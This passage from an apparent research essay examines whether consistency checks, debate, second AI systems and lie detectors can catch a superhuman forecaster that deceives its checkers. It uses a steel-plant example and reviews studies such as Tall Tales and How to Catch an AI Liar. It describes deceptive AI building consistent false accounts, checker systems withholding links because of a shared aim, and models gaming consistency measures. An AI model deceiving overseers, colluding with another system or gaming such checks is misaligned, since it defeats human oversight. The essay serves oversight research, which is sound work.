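Using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, so four rounds would take 49⁴, or almost six million, at an estimated cost of $2,500 per question even with the cheap gpt-4o-mini. They therefore adjusted that model using only negation, only paraphrase, both together, or only expected evidence. For expected evidence, they brought in up to four different related questions in turn instead of applying the program to its own output.

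The table shows the average violations on news questions before any adjustment and after four rounds.

| Check | Original | Adjusted on negation | Adjusted on paraphrase | Adjusted on expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| And–or | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
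| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Or | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Double conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.044 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Each adjustment improved the check it targeted. Adjusting on negation removed almost 90% of the negation violations and helped with four other checks. But it doubled the violations on the conditional and "but" checks, made the "and" check almost six times worse, and reduced accuracy. The researchers conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy or the checks they didn't adjust for.

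Repairing a failure on one check can cause a failure on another. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a forecaster gives 60% to $P$, 50% to $Q$ if $P$ happens, and 30% to both happening. It passes the conditional check exactly, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But it gives only 40% to "not both", when it should give 70%. Adjusting on negation, which repairs each forecast only against its own opposite, raises the forecast for "both" from 30% to about 44.5%. If the other two forecasts already agree with their opposites, they don't change, and the forecaster now fails the conditional check with a score of 0.023.

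The exception is the expected evidence check. Adjusting forecasts on it lowered the average violation on all ten checks and slightly improved the Brier score. The researchers had hoped for this, since the method makes the forecaster take related events into account, but they don't regard the evidence as clear. The share of question pairs failing the negation check also rose from 43% to 53%, even though the average violation fell. The result is still the study's best sign that improving consistency on one check can improve it on others, and it came from a check that connects separate events instead of rewording a single one.

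These results support both the optimist and the pessimist. A checker who ran only the negation check on the adjusted forecaster would think it had greatly improved, when it had become less accurate. A checker therefore learns little from passes once somebody has adjusted the system to produce them. But the conditional check would have revealed the problem, because the adjustment didn't happen to fix the failures on that check too. A checker can keep some checks secret from the developers and use them to test whether an improvement is real.

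Paleka and colleagues similarly warn that a model trained with rewards for consistency could learn to satisfy the measure without forecasting better. They suggest having an adversarial AI write checks that it expects the model to fail. That would make the known checks harder to game, but the adversary could only write checks based on facts it has.

This experiment and the one with GPT-4 both adjusted the model's answers after training, without changing the model. That may be why the improvements were narrow. Training could instead change how the model connects its beliefs.

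### Training on coherence

A method called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, trains a model on answers that it has chosen because they fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a pretrained model, one that has only learned to predict text, and a set of claims without labels. The model labels the claims true or false, and the method searches for labels $y_i$ of the claims $x_i$ that maximise

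$$\alpha \sum_i \log \Pr(y_i \mid x_i, \text{ all the other labelled claims}) \;-\; \text{number of contradictions}.$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. $\alpha$ sets how much weight this gets relative to contradictions. Labels contradict each other when they break a simple rule, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time, fixing any contradictions as it goes. It usually keeps a change only if the total improves. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

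On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the trained model was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for a model trained on the correct labels. On checking solutions to school maths problems, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. The method also did well on a task where the model outperformed people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human annotators identified the man's post 60% of the time and the trained model about 80%. Presumably the model used links between writing style and gender that the annotators didn't notice.

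This supports the idea that coherence is a general property, but simple rules contributed little to the accuracy. An older method that relies only on simple logical consistency reached 63% on TruthfulQA and 67% on the maths task. When Wen and colleagues removed the logical rules from ICM, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. The rules were essential on a third task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, because without them the search nearly always gave every example the same label. The researchers think mutual predictability matters most, and that it probably enforces complicated consistencies that general logical checks can't capture. If so, the check uses linking facts the model has already learned. For a model that has learned the steel capacity figure, "the steelworks closes" and "output stays up" would be hard to predict from each other, even if no human had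 written a rule about it.

The method can only bring out concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the model did no better than chance at picking the preferred poem from a pair, because its concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. The method might also miss a linking fact that is in the model but rarely associated with the question. The researchers also say that humans still have to check whether the model has interpreted the task as intended.

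Like true labels, labels that describe what an educated person would believe are free of contradictions and easy to predict from one another. On these tasks such labels would mostly be right, so we can't tell from the high scores whether the method finds the truth or what an educated person would believe.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the whole set. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people choose that pair. Picking the most popular sauce for each food separately would therefore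 miss the most popular combination, which is mayonnaise on both.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy when a model learns from a few labelled examples and sets of answers with low coherence are penalised. The bound is highest when the pretrained model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the real world, so the value of coherence depends on the quality of what the model has already learned. They acknowledge that a method with the best worst-case bound can still do worse than others on typical problems, and they ran no direct comparison. For training on coherence alone, without labelled examples, they offer only a conjecture and a heuristic argument.

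Their experiments also suggest that a system can be too coherent. A small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems in light of its other answers. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, so many runs got worse after their peak. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed, and the researchers suspect the process had settled on answers that were highly coherent but often wrong. They recommend stopping early, but it is hard to know when to stop if nobody can grade the answers.

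In another experiment, a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored GPT-5's solutions to groups of about five related maths problems. When it judged the solutions one at a time, it gave higher scores to deliberately misleading solutions than to honest ones. But the honest solutions scored higher when the score measured how much the solutions in a group helped predict one another. A weak checker thus detected a difference that nobody had written a rule for. The misleading solutions had to be "incorrect but convincing", which is easier than also making them fit together.

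### A test with checks that only experts can write

All these studies measured either accuracy or performance on checks that an outsider could write. A direct test would train a model on some checks and then measure its failures on others that only experts could write.

Steel analysts could write sets of forecasting questions linked by facts about plants, contracts and raw materials. The experimenters would show contradictory answers to people outside the industry and keep only the sets where these people accept the answers as consistent. They would then train one copy of a model to pass logical checks like the ten above, and give a second copy the same amount of training without rewarding consistency. Both copies would then answer the remaining questions.

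The experimenters would also have to ask each copy, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the linking facts, because a failure caused by a missing fact isn't evidence about whether consistency is general. They should measure accuracy too, and include questions like the one about the steelworks closing while output stays up. Otherwise, a copy that had only learned to move its forecasts towards 50% could seem to have improved.

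Passing known checks would be a reasonable guide to passing unknown ones if the first copy contradicted itself much less often than the second on the analysts' questions. If the first copy improved only on the logical checks, passing them would be weak evidence that it would pass unknown ones.

Even expert checks rely on facts that some human knows. To get closer to the case of a superhuman system, the experimenters could vary how specialised the facts are, from those any newspaper reader would know to those only a few analysts know. If the benefit of training held steady across that range, it might well extend to facts that nobody knows yet. If it shrank as the facts became more obscure, the experimenters would have little reason to expect any benefit beyond what experts know.

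## Can another AI system supply the missing facts?

A checker who can't find an expert could turn to a second AI system. Suppose the checker receives the two steel forecasts, 60% for the closure and 30% for a fall in output, and sees no conflict. The checker gives both to a second system that has as much information as the forecaster. Its output includes the fact that the country's other plants are too small to make up for the closure, and cites the register that lists their capacities. The checker confirms this in the register and now has the linking fact.

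Under this proposal, the second system finds the link and the checker only has to confirm it. The checker can do this without trusting the second system, because a false capacity figure wouldn't match the register. But when the second system reports nothing, the checker has to rely on trust. The two outputs may be compatible, or the second system may have missed the conflict or withheld it, and the checker has nothing to look up to find out which.

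### What confirming a link takes

How much the proposal helps depends on the work that confirmation requires:

- Looking up a source. The capacity of a steel plant, the text of a bail statute and the temperature that kills a species of bacteria are usually on record somewhere. The checker needs only a pointer and a source it trusts.
- Following a short argument. Suppose the university that wants to fit its exams into four days has two sessions a day, or eight in all. A second system could name nine courses, every two of which have a student in common. No two of these exams can share a session, so eight sessions aren't enough. A clerk can confirm this by finding one shared student for each of the 36 pairs.
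- Trusting a long search or calculation. Nobody can follow a 115-move win with two knights, and some impossible timetables contain no convenient group of nine courses. The checker then has to rely on the program that did the search, or run another one.

The proposal therefore works best when a superhuman system's advantage comes from having more recorded facts than people do. It works less well when the advantage comes from calculation. It doesn't work at all if only the first system observed the fact. For example, if the model that runs a laboratory has the only thermometer, no other system can supply the temperature the culture reached.

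### A stronger Go program as examiner

In an experiment with the board game Go, a program supplied links and people confirmed them. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) took positions from recorded games and added one or two "meaningless" stones, which gain their owner no more than passing would. A stone inside territory that one player already controls is often meaningless. Adding a meaningless stone shouldn't change who is winning or which move is best. But whether a stone is meaningless depends on the whole position, so a checker can't apply this rule as mechanically as the one about rotating a chessboard.

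The researchers used KataGo, the strongest of the four programs they tested, as an "examiner", running 800 simulations (steps of search) per position. They accepted a stone as meaningless if the examiner estimated that it changed the chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. They then looked for positions that a program handled well before the stones were added and badly afterwards. In a value error, the program's estimate of the winning chance was off by at least 50 points. In a move error, the program chose a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 points.

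The tests covered 99 games, some played by professionals and some by AI systems. When the four programs used only their neural networks, without search, adding two stones produced value errors in 98% to 100% of games and move errors in 92% to 97%. One bad position was enough for a game to count, and each game offered about 600,000 altered positions, so the figures don't show how often the programs go wrong in ordinary play.

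Search made KataGo more robust. The next table shows the results for 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself.

| Simulations by the tested program | Games with a value error | Games with a move error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives 58% as the rate for losing moves, but the detailed results give it as the rate for value errors. Lan and colleagues note that the best Go programs already play at a superhuman level with 50 simulations.

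Three amateur players then reviewed 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the other 10% after more thought and discussion. They also judged the bad moves, using the program's choice in the original position as a hint. They could confirm every error by a network without search, but only 70% of the errors by programs with search. Search had removed the blunders that were obvious to people and left subtler ones. If this continues as systems improve, examiners will find more and more errors that people can't confirm.

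Another experiment used NoGo, a game with no human experts, and an older program took the human's place. The older program had lost all 1,000 games against the tested program, but in 10 of 20 games the search found a bad move that the older program could recognise as bad. A checker can apparently confirm some errors made by a much stronger system.

The examiner sometimes shared the tested program's mistakes, since both relied on similar networks. Lan and colleagues dealt with this by giving it a hint. Let $V(s)$ be the examiner's estimate of the winning chance for the player to move, $s'$ the altered position, $a^*$ the best move in the original position, and $s'_{a^*}$ the altered position after that move. They replaced the examiner's estimate $V(s')$ by

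$$\max\bigl(V(s'),\; 1 - V(s'_{a^*})\bigr).$$

This forces the examiner to consider a good move that it might have overlooked. The method can reportedly find errors even when the examiner and the tested program are the same, so one copy can correct another if it gets some help that the other didn't have.

### How well language models notice contradictions

Outside games, the second system would probably be a language model. It would have to detect that two outputs conflict and supply the fact that links them. Most tests make this easier by putting all the facts in the prompt.

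In the fictional-map test in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, o4-mini caught nearly every contradiction, o1-mini caught 91%, DeepSeek-R1 caught 58%, and GPT-4o caught few. But all 380 inputs were contradictory, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. The inputs may also have been very similar, with every question about the same contradictory set of statements, because the paper's fictional map has 20 places, which make exactly 380 ordered pairs.

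*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on chains of premises. When the premises contradicted each other, the model had to notice this instead of calling the conclusion true or false. All five instruction-tuned models scored 0. Of three models trained to reason at length, gpt-oss-20b scored 72.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 84%, and the other two scored about 50%. These models are far smaller than the best ones of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about frontier models. Some models that failed could still follow long chains of consistent premises, which shows that noticing a contradiction is a separate skill.

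The task is harder when the facts are scattered. In the experiments by Gokul and colleagues, the contradictions lay within one document, between two, or among three, and the model received those documents mixed in with others. For the best of the four models, Claude 3 Sonnet with an instruction to think step by step, 95% of the contradictions it reported were real, but it found only 57% of those present. Without the instruction, it found 30%. The models date from 2024 and some of the test material was faulty, but this pattern of few false reports and many missed contradictions is bad in a checker's assistant. A checker who confirms every link can spend time discarding false reports, but can't act on conflicts the assistant doesn't report. The assistant should therefore report possible conflicts even when the evidence for them is weak.

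In practice, the prompt won't contain the linking fact, so the model will have to recall it or search for it. A model that recalls a fact may still not use it. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* describes an attempt to teach small models the dates of events and the coordinates of places. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the positions of US states and similar places rose from 27% to 96%, but its answers about which of two places lay further north or east contradicted each other about as often as before. The size of the change is doubtful because the paper gives different figures elsewhere for inconsistency before this training.

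Searching raises a different problem, since a linking fact is harder to find than a direct contradiction. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) tests CLAIRE, a program that looks for conflicting facts in Wikipedia for people to review. It may take ten steps and fetches 15 passages with each query. CLAIRE's search is close to the proposal, but a page on the capacity of the other steel plants does not conflict with either forecast by itself, so a search for passages that conflict with one forecast would miss it.

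### Debate and cross-examination

A single assistant may miss a link or withhold it. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, rewards a system for exposing its opponent's errors to a judge who knows less than either system. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one system reviewing a large change that another has made to a program. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value. The author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then attacks one step, a call to a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

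Two AI systems could debate the steel forecasts in the same way. If one argues that other plants could make up for the closure, its opponent can ask which plants, and how much each could add. The judge can then look up those figures. A checker without knowledge of the industry might not have thought to ask, or might have accepted a vague reply.

The judge can also question separate copies of a system. If a debater gives a suspicious figure for one plant, the judge can ask a fresh copy that hasn't seen the debate for the same figure. Without the debate as context, the copy can't tailor its answer to help the debater. This catches a lie that the debater made up on the spot, but copies that would all choose the same false account will still agree.

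### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debater can also win with a flawed argument if its opponent can't locate the flaw. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen in debate experiments.

The standard example uses a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the candidates for the smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent has run the quick test and knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. If the opponent challenges a range at random, it will probably pick a true claim and lose. A judge could run the quick test too, but the example stands for cases in which the debaters have good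 grounds for doubt that the judge can't follow.

Prover-estimator debate tries to remove this advantage by letting the opponent express doubt without locating the flaw. It works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the true answer is yes. The prover receives a first, small payment, which is higher on average the more probable the estimator considers the prover's answer.
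2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims that settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including for their combinations.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the original question. If it differs from the old one in the direction that the prover named, the prover wins an amount proportional to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount.
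5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it, with higher stakes.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, a human judges it. The last payment depends on how far the estimator's probability was from the human's verdict.

Every reward after the first, until the human gets involved, depends on a consistency check. The prover looks for two sets of probabilities from the estimator that are inconsistent with each other, much as a bettor looks for arbitrage.

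The estimator can now defend itself against the ten ranges. It puts a 10% chance on each range being the one with the factor, so each subclaim gets a probability of 90%, while the claim that all ten are true gets 0%. These probabilities are consistent. If the prover goes on to a range without a factor, the estimator's 90% was only 10 points too low, so the prover gains little. In ordinary debate, the prover would have won the argument by choosing that range.

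Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. They use a number $\rho$ that measures how fragile an argument is, and the number of levels $d$ into which it divides. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a sufficiently robust argument can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does. And for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

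$$\frac{\Pr(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that the designers can make as small as they like by giving the estimator more computing power. Lying therefore earns less than honesty. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, though, and the bound on how much more contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round. For ten subclaims this is already over a billion, so the guarantee is practical only if each round has very few.

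An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. Removing the majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument that needs all of 100 subclaims to be true is much more fragile, with a $\rho$ of 100. If an estimator gives each of those subclaims a 1% chance of being the only false one, these chances add up to 100%, and the conclusion's probability falls to zero.

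The estimator should respond this way to a liar who has hidden one false subclaim among 100. If neither side can find the flaw, an honest argument with 100 essential steps looks the same as the liar's, so the method has to reject both. An honest prover will therefore lose if it has only fragile arguments. This protects the judge from false claims, but it can also leave real links unconfirmed. The prover could probably establish the steel link, which needs only a few facts with good sources. It would have more trouble with a contradiction that depends on every one of 229 moves in a chess ending.

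All of this is theoretical. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false, and three of the present authors found and corrected the error. The theorem also assumes that the human's verdict in the last round is correct.

### People who check an AI system's answers

Experiments with people suggest that even the last step can go wrong. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). On the factual questions, conversations that led to a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 human messages against 5.6 for wrong answers, and people did best when they sent no messages.

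Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy does better than either the person or the model alone as long as each knows things the other doesn't, but it stops helping once the model knows everything the person does. The evidence that participants used it is indirect, because harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. On a second set of questions, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, there was no link between conversation length and success.

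They then ran two experiments of their own with questions that most participants couldn't answer unaided. In the smaller one, 192 people answered four questions each with the help of GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it scored 69%, which was significantly worse. People who also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone.

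The main experiment comes closer to having a second system point the checker to the missing fact. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own estimate, then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

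GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants' final answers were right 73% of the time with the guiding questions and 74% without them, so the guidance didn't help, and neither group did better than if they had simply believed the model. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after their research. Their confidence rose less than it did when GPT-4 was right, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But many said they had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as a sign that it was right.

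Part of the problem was the quality of the guidance. GPT-4 answered 12 of the questions incorrectly, and subject experts judged that only 39% of its guiding questions for those 12 were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. Each of the 12 had at least one useful guiding question, but participants couldn't tell it from the others or couldn't use it in 20 minutes. This suggests that a second system should name a specific fact and a source instead of suggesting topics to look into.

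The results apply to laypeople, a 2023 model and very simple kinds of help. Recchia and colleagues stress that little can be concluded from them about stronger methods, such as debate with several rounds. But they also cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's review of 106 experiments, which found that when an AI system was better than people at a task, people working with it usually did worse than the system alone.

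### Shared blind spots and shared aims

The second system may have the same gaps as the first, particularly if it is a copy or learned from the same data. Let $m$ be the share of contradictions that each of two systems misses, and $r$ the correlation between their misses. Both miss a share of

$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m).$$

*Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) uses two language models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, to check whether formal mathematical statements match the originals in ordinary language. Each wrongly accepted about 9% of the statements that didn't match. Both would accept the same mismatched statement 0.8% of the time if their errors were independent, 4.9% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and 9% if they were identical. Requiring both models to approve a statement caught more mismatches than using one model, so their errors weren't identical, even though the models come from the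 same family.

This is encouraging, but the models had both texts and were looking for translation errors. Two systems are more likely to fail together if the cause is a fact missing from their training data. They may also inherit a gap from their teachers. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) describes how a strong model trained by a weaker one can become confidently wrong on cases in the weaker one's blind spots. If people are the weaker teachers of every system, a second opinion may repeat human mistakes.

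The problem is harder if both systems share an aim, such as getting the checker to believe the steel forecasts, because the second system can then leave out the other plants. Debate gives it a reason to mention the other plants, since it gains whatever its opponent loses, but only if it values winning more than the shared aim.

A checker could test for this by planting contradictions whose linking facts it already knows and seeing whether the second system reports those facts. However, a deceptive system might report only the facts it expects the checker to know, so the test would have to use facts that the system thinks the checker lacks.

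### Removing a fact to see whether it comes back

Experimenters can create that situation by giving the test to a checker who lacks the fact. They could start with the contradictory pairs that steel analysts wrote and the fact that links each pair. The checkers could be people outside the industry, or an older language model whose training ended before anyone published the fact. Experimenters would keep only the pairs that the checker accepts without the fact and rejects with it. The second system would then see the two outputs, but not the fact, and tell the checker about any link it found.

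The main result would be the share of contradictory pairs in which the second system names a fact that makes the outputs incompatible and the checker confirms it. If the second system names the fact for 80% of the pairs and the checker confirms 70% of those, the checker catches 56% of the contradictions it would otherwise have missed. Reporting the two percentages separately would show whether the second system or the checker fails more often. Testing an equal number of compatible pairs would show how often the second system persuades the checker of a link that doesn't exist.

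Recording whether the checker rejects the pair isn't enough, because it might do so for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) criticise research on supervising AI systems in *FindTheFlaws* for mostly measuring whether judges reach the right verdict, and rarely whether they find the real error. Their collection includes arguments that correctly call a piece of code faulty but misidentify the fault.

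The experimenters should run the test separately with a copy of the system that produced the outputs, a system from another developer, and a system instructed to hide links whenever it can do so unnoticed. If the copy restores far fewer facts than the other developer's system, shared blind spots are a serious problem. If the system instructed to hide links restores almost no facts and the checker doesn't notice, a second system helps only a checker who already has reason to trust it.

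## How hard is it to keep a false account consistent?

Even if no second system reveals how little steel the other plants can make, the deceptive forecaster still has to keep its answers consistent. A compatible false account passes every sound check, but the proof of this assumes that the model can find such an account and stick to it. An honest model doesn't have to do this, because true answers are already consistent with each other. If keeping a false account consistent is hard enough, a checker could catch a deceptive model without knowing the fact it is lying about.

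### How one lie about steel leads to others

If the steelworks closes, the deceptive forecaster gives national output a 55% chance of staying at 5 million tonnes or more. Let $C$ be the claim that the other plants can make that much next year. Output can stay up after a closure only if $C$ is true. Since the forecaster also gives the closure a 60% chance, it has to give $C$ a probability of at least

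$$0.6 \times 0.55 = 0.33,$$

although it knows that the right figure is close to zero. The lie about the link has forced a lie about capacity.

The checker can then ask about the plants one at a time. Suppose there are four, which can make 1.5, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.5 million tonnes, or 4 million in all. The forecaster has to claim that at least one may be able to make much more, say 1.9 million tonnes at the third. That plant would need furnaces, power and scrap metal for the extra million tonnes, so the forecaster would also have to lie when asked about the electricity grid, the scrap trade and local jobs. It could say that it doesn't know, but people would soon wonder why a superhuman forecaster didn't know how big the country's steel plants were.

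The checker can also put these questions to separate copies of the forecaster. Honest copies agree because they all report the real capacities, but lying copies have to add the missing steel to the same plant. Suppose each copy picks the third plant 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Two copies then agree with a probability of

$$0.9^2 + 3\left(\tfrac{0.1}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.81.$$

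If the false account contains ten unrelated details like this, two copies agree on all ten only about 13% of the time. The real rate is probably higher, because most details would follow from a few main ones, and copies of one model tend to make the same choices.

Old answers are another problem for a lying forecaster, because the checker can compare them with whatever people learn later. If each month brings one new fact with a 2% chance of contradicting the account, the account has about a 30% chance of lasting five years. The forecaster can improve these odds by avoiding claims that people are likely to investigate, but then it has to predict what they will discover as well as guess what they already know. The discovery may also come too late to help the checker, for instance if the steelworks has already closed.

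People also act on a forecaster's answers. A power company might ask how much electricity the third plant will need if the steelworks closes. If the forecaster sticks to its false account, the company may build a power line for furnaces that don't exist, and will stop trusting the forecasts. If it gives the true figure, it contradicts what it told the checker. A forecaster could avoid this by lying only about things nobody acts on, but such lies would seldom gain it much.

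How hard it is to keep a false account consistent depends on how many other facts it has to fit. If the model that runs a laboratory lies about how warm a culture got one night, and somebody has since thrown the culture away, the checker may have nothing left to compare with the report. Lying about a steel plant is much harder, because the lie has to fit what the plant's suppliers, customers and neighbours know.

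### Does inconsistency become a better sign of lying?

Fluri and colleagues think GPT-4 almost certainly failed their forecasting checks because of gaps in its knowledge and reasoning, not because hidden goals made it lie. They predicted in 2023 that as models improve, inconsistency will become rarer and "a better signal of lying". Contradictions caused by honest mistakes currently far outnumber any caused by lies, and better models should make fewer honest mistakes.

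Bayes' rule shows what this prediction depends on. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases in which a model lies, $l$ the chance that a check finds a contradiction in those cases, and $h$ the chance that it finds one when the model is honest. Then

$$\Pr(\text{lie} \mid \text{contradiction}) = \frac{\pi\, l}{\pi\, l + (1-\pi)\, h}.$$

The table gives three made-up examples in which the model lies 1% of the time.

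| Model | Contradictions when honest ($h$) | Contradictions when lying ($l$) | Chance that a contradiction means a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Strong model, lying still hard | 0.1% | 5% | 34% |
| Strong model, lying now easy | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |

Inconsistency becomes a better sign of lying only if $l$ falls more slowly than $h$. Even then, the checker may be worse off. In the second row, a contradiction is strong evidence of a lie, but the check catches only 5% of lies, compared with 20% for the weak model.

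The counterargument is that whatever makes a model more consistent when it is honest also helps it to lie. To keep the steel account consistent, the forecaster has to work out what would be true if the third plant were twice as big. Good forecasters need this skill anyway, because they have to say what would follow from events that may never happen. The liar still has more to do, since it has to track the real plants as well as the invented capacity. This should keep $l$ above $h$ as long as the work is difficult, but for a capable enough model the difference could become too small to measure.

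Fluri and colleagues hope that interrogation will make it harder for a model to lie. But they also have some sympathy for AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that it will probably be harder to detect a deceptive model by its behaviour than to avoid creating one.

### The judge that was wrong about fruit

*Tall Tales* (2023) provides early evidence for both sides of this argument. Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues tested language models up to GPT-4 and measured consistency in two ways. They asked each of ten questions in several wordings, and wrote ten everyday situations for each of 12 facts. In one situation, the model had to suggest a snack for a man whose doctor had told him to eat more potassium. Choosing a banana over an apple indicated that the model treated bananas as richer in potassium. A model's score was the share of related prompts on which its answers agreed.

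The largest base version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, scoring under 10% on the reworded questions and about 50% on the situations. Later versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions scored up to 75% and 80%. GPT-4 scored above 90% on both with techniques such as reasoning step by step or taking the most common of five answers. The samples were small and the trend had exceptions, including a version of GPT-3.5 that beat GPT-4 on the reworded questions. The researchers suspect that small models did badly simply because they didn't know the answers. Still, the results fit the prediction that better models contradict themselves less.

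The researchers then studied how models learn to give false answers. They built a language model judge that marked answers to reading questions as true or false. It was usually right, but it had learned to reverse the two labels on questions about fruit. They trained other models to give answers that this judge would accept, and varied the share of training questions about fruit.

Larger models were better at matching their falsehoods to the judge's mistakes. GPT-3.5 learned to do this about equally well whether 25% or 75% of its training questions were about fruit, but the share mattered more for smaller models. When every training question was about fruit, the models gave false answers on other subjects too.

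GPT-3.5 also seemed to base its false answers on the true ones. When a passage said that apples were low in potassium, the model answered that they were high in it, and when the passage said they were high, the model answered that they were low. When the researchers asked whether it was sure, it often stood by a false answer, although they hadn't trained it to. Smaller models confirmed or withdrew their answers more or less at random.

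But GPT-3.5's answers weren't always consistent. After this training, it described bananas as green. When it had to choose a fruit for a girl to paint, and her favourite colour was yellow, its answer was an apple, which fits the lie. But when an artist wanted to add a splash of yellow to a still life, its answer was a banana. A checker who had never seen a banana could have noticed that these two choices were inconsistent.

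This is one anecdote about an old model whose training rewarded single false answers, never a whole false account. It suggests that a model can learn to give false answers without learning to build a whole false account. The researchers also assumed that their models couldn't pretend to share their developers' aims, so none of these models was strategically deceptive in the sense that matters here.

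### Questions that have nothing to do with the lie

Lying may also change how a model answers questions about other subjects. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used this idea to build a detector that needs no knowledge of the disputed fact. They counted an answer as a lie if it was wrong and the model answered the same question correctly under normal conditions. After a suspected lie, the detector asks a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, each in a separate continuation of the conversation. Some are about lying, some about unrelated facts, and some are nonsense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" A simple statistical formula then turns the answers into a probability that the model lied.

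The detector combines many answers, so no single answer has to reveal much. For example, one question was whether the previous statement was accurate. In one dataset, lying models answered yes 73% of the time and honest models 95%. A "no" therefore multiplies the odds of a lie by 27/5, or 5.4, and a "yes" lowers them by about a quarter.

Accuracy here means the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Five training examples were enough for an AUROC above 0.9, except when all the questions were ambiguous. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the detector only on GPT-3.5 instructed to lie, but it also worked on other models, on models trained to lie, on flattering lies that agreed with a user's mistake, and on lies in a sales role-play.

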